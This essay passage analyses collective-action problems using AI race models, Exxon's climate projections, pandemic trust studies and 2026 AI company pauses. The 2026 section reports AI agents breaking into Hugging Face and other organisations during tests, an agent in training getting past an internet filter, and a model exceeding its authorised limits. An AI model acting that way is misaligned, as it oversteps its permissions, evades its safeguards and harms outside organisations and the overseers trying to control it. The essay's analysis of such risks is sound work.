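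A national regulator may also consider only its own citizens. If a country would receive the whole $10 billion and suffer 4 per cent of the damage, it would gain on average as long as the chance of disaster was below 0.25 per cent, 25 times the limit for the world. A treaty can make each country take account of harm to others, provided it makes staying out expensive, as the Montreal Protocol did with trade restrictions.

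The disaster might also kill the company's owners along with everyone else. If they counted that as a loss of $1 trillion, they would stop at a 1 per cent chance of disaster instead of 10 per cent. Hardly anyone would take a step for money if they understood that it would probably kill them, so intelligence does offer protection in this case.

That protection weakens if somebody else would take the step anyway. If the owners think a rival is 90 per cent likely to go ahead if they refuse, refusing removes only a tenth of the danger, and they would again go ahead at any risk below 10 per cent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of something similar among governments, and suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

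### Why rivals who know more can take more risk

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working well and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

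A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams are bitter rivals, with an enmity of 1 and abilities between 0 and 2. If neither knows its own ability or its rival's, each expects to win half the time. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it adds a full percentage point of risk, which averages out to half a point. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams may as well be completely safe.

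Now suppose both teams know that one of them is ahead by 0.3. If the leader takes full precautions, the other team will overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7, because it prefers a nearly 70 per cent chance of success to a rival's victory. The leader can prevent this by cutting its own safety to 0.3, since the other team could not then overtake even with no precautions. The leader still wins, but with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

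A team that knows only its own ability takes more risk if it is weak, because it will probably lose and the extra danger matters only if it would have won anyway. Disaster therefore becomes likely when every team happens to be weak.

Here are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for some illustrative values:

| Teams | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
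|---|---|---|---|
| Two, enmity 1, abilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two, enmity 0.5, abilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five, enmity 1, abilities from 0 to 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two, enmity 0.5, abilities from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the model, teams that know nothing about anyone's ability are always at least as safe as teams that do. But knowing everyone's ability isn't always worse than knowing only one's own, as the last row shows. The teams in that row are less hostile and differ less in ability, so they gain more by cutting corners.

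Every team in the model reasons perfectly, and a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for the others, yet the teams still take the risk. Making them all more able by the same amount would change nothing, because who wins depends only on the differences between them. If greater intelligence allowed more teams to enter the race, the danger would grow. Less enmity between the teams would reduce the danger, but that is a change in what they want, not in how intelligent they are.

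*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the same point without the mathematics. Competing teams may know how hard it is to make AI safe and still be tempted to move resources from safety to winning. One remedy would be to make winning worth less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) considers having companies promise to give away much of any enormous profit from AI.

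The finding about knowledge depends on the teams competing without an agreement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies choose how fast to advance towards a safety limit that rises over time. They can go on racing for ever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. Keeping to a slower pace is harder when they can't see each other's abilities. So secrecy may reduce the danger when rivals have no agreement, but increase it when they are trying to keep one.

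Racing may also be against a government's own interests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that governments may overestimate what they would gain by reaching AGI first, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race too. If so, a government could realize this and stop, without caring any more about the rest of the world. That would be a good example of the strong claim, but the same reasoning wouldn't stop a race that did serve a government's interests.

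### What Exxon's scientists knew

Oil companies profit from a product whose harm falls almost entirely on other people. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) tested how well Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999, understood that harm. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists, found 16 projections of global temperature dated between 1977 and 2003, and compared them with later temperatures. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, usually with academic colleagues.

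Ten of the 16 projections matched the later warming within the margin of error. Of the other six, four were too low and two were too high. The 16 projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C average of 18 projections by academic and government scientists.

Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 per cent is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming the temperature would stay the same. The company's own models averaged 72 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the academic and government ones. The much more famous predictions that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

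The company's scientists were also right to reject the idea of a coming ice age and to expect human-caused warming to become detectable in about 2000. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect.

The company told the public something different. An internal memo from 1988 recommended emphasising the uncertainty of the science. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people lacked "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the climate would differ between carbon dioxide levels of 450 and 600 parts per million, because "the models simply are not that good". Exxon had projected in 1982 that the difference would be 1.3°C.

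Supran and Oreskes have given expert help to some of the people suing oil companies, so they aren't neutral, but anyone can check the projections against the temperature record. ExxonMobil made some of the science public, since five of the twelve documents containing projections were published papers. The company and its defenders reject the accusation that it knew about the danger and misled people.

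The scientists made the projections, but executives decided what to say about them. Cleverer scientists could have made little difference, because the projections were already about as good as anybody's. Cleverer executives might not have acted differently either, because the better they understood which policies the science might lead to, the more clearly they could see what those policies would cost the company.

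### Preparedness and trust in the pandemic

Ordinary people face a smaller version of the same choice during a pandemic. Someone with a slight cough who goes to a party gets all the enjoyment, while most of the harm falls on the people they infect. Expert knowledge helps only if enough people act on it even when they would rather not.

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries between January 2020 and September 2021 to find out why some had far more infections than others, and why infected people were more likely to die in some countries. They first adjusted for things that governments can't quickly change, such as age, altitude and income.

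Two of the measures tested were the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on things like laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency plans, and a similar set of assessments run by the World Health Organization. Neither was meaningfully related to infections or to the share of infected people who died. Burundi and the Dominican Republic had low scores but did well on both outcomes. The United States ranked first on the index in 2019, but three of the index's authors later called the country's response inadequate, according to the GHS Index website.

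Countries had fewer infections if more people trusted the government, and especially if more people trusted one another. Assuming that trust caused the difference, Bollyky and colleagues estimated that infections worldwide would have been 12.9 per cent lower if trust in government had been at least as high everywhere as in Denmark. They would have been 40.3 per cent lower if trust between people had been at least that high. One possible reason is that vaccination was more common in the more trusting middle-income and rich countries.

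The second estimate is very large, with an uncertainty range of 24 to 51 per cent. The study can't show that trust was the cause, because people trust each other less in countries with more inequality and corruption, which might also spread disease in other ways. Trust was not related to the share of infected people who died. The infection numbers were also estimates, and most of the variation between countries remained unexplained. But *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* also found lower mortality in the more trusting parts of a single country.

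Critics have mostly challenged the finding about preparedness. Countries with good laboratories detect more of their COVID-19 deaths and tend to have older populations, so they can look worse than countries that hardly test anyone. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, conclude that the apparent failure of the index comes largely from overly simple analysis.

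*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows how much correcting the death figures can change the result. After 300 days, countries with a 10 per cent higher preparedness score had about 3 per cent more reported deaths. Once the figures were corrected for missing deaths and for age, those countries had about 10 per cent fewer deaths. Neither difference was clearly larger than chance could produce.

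The most direct reply is *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023). They compared index scores with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, in 183 countries. Before they adjusted for age, countries with higher scores had slightly more excess deaths, though this could have been chance. After the adjustment, those countries had clearly fewer, with a correlation of −0.39. But the link didn't appear when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Two of the researchers, Jennifer Nuzzo and Jessica Bell, had helped write the index.

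Several researchers from the Lancet study replied with a letter titled "Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures must properly account for national income" (Dieleman, Murray and colleagues, 2024). Ledesma and colleagues had included income in their analysis, so the two sides seem to disagree about how to account for it.

A later study gives the letter some support. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that, among 59 countries, those with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when they compared rich countries only with each other, and less rich countries only with each other. Splitting the countries into two groups makes any link harder to detect, but the index does seem to have partly measured wealth.

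The critics are probably right that preparedness helped more than the first comparisons suggested, but their own figures don't suggest that expertise was enough. In the data of Ledesma and colleagues, excess deaths had a correlation of −0.60 with government effectiveness and −0.37 with public confidence in government, but only −0.14 with laboratory strength and −0.11 with the number of trained epidemiologists. These figures don't adjust for income, and rich countries usually have more effective governments. Still, they fit the view in *Are we prepared for the next pandemic?* that the abilities these scores measure are necessary but not sufficient.

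### AI companies in 2026

AI companies can profit from systems whose dangers fall mostly on others, and they are racing one another. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic presumably reasoned that a company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors. Its new policy resembles the leader's behavior in the race model, where precautions depend on the size of the lead.

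That summer, several companies did hold back. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that it then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had stopped outside tests of hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

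Some people inside the industry wanted a more general slowdown. In July, employees signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the independent evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

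OpenAI paused again later that month. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in training had got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

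These pauses are evidence that understanding a danger can restrain people who profit from taking the risk. OpenAI gave up training time and a planned product while its competitors kept working. If companies always behaved as the race model predicts, OpenAI would more likely have hidden the test results and released the AI model.

The evidence is weaker for a danger that would strike only once. Most of these decisions followed incidents or worrying tests in the companies' own systems, so nobody had to rely on abstract reasoning about a distant disaster. The companies also stood to bear some of the harm. By September, a senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and customers might not want an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers. The companies' interests may therefore have been closer to the public's than they would be if the danger had not yet caused any accidents.

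The restraint was also partial. Between its two pauses, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its "critical" category for hacking ability. Only a small group of testers can use the most dangerous abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. That may be a sensible compromise, but the company that decided whether the safeguards were good enough also stood to earn money from the release.

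Independent evaluators could help with this if they were free to report what they found. They might also make it easier for rivals to keep to an agreed pace, since hidden abilities make that harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, letting rivals see how close they are can make the race more dangerous. The effect of the evaluators' reports would therefore depend on who saw them and whether the companies had agreed to slow down.

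On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

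OpenAI had asked for more than this on 9 September, when, according to Reuters, it called for mandatory national rules. A company might want such rules because they would burden smaller competitors, or because it is willing to slow down only if its rivals have to do the same. In that case, its leaders understand the collective-action problem and are asking for an institution that could solve it. The accord doesn't provide one, because it sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks its promise to gain a lead.
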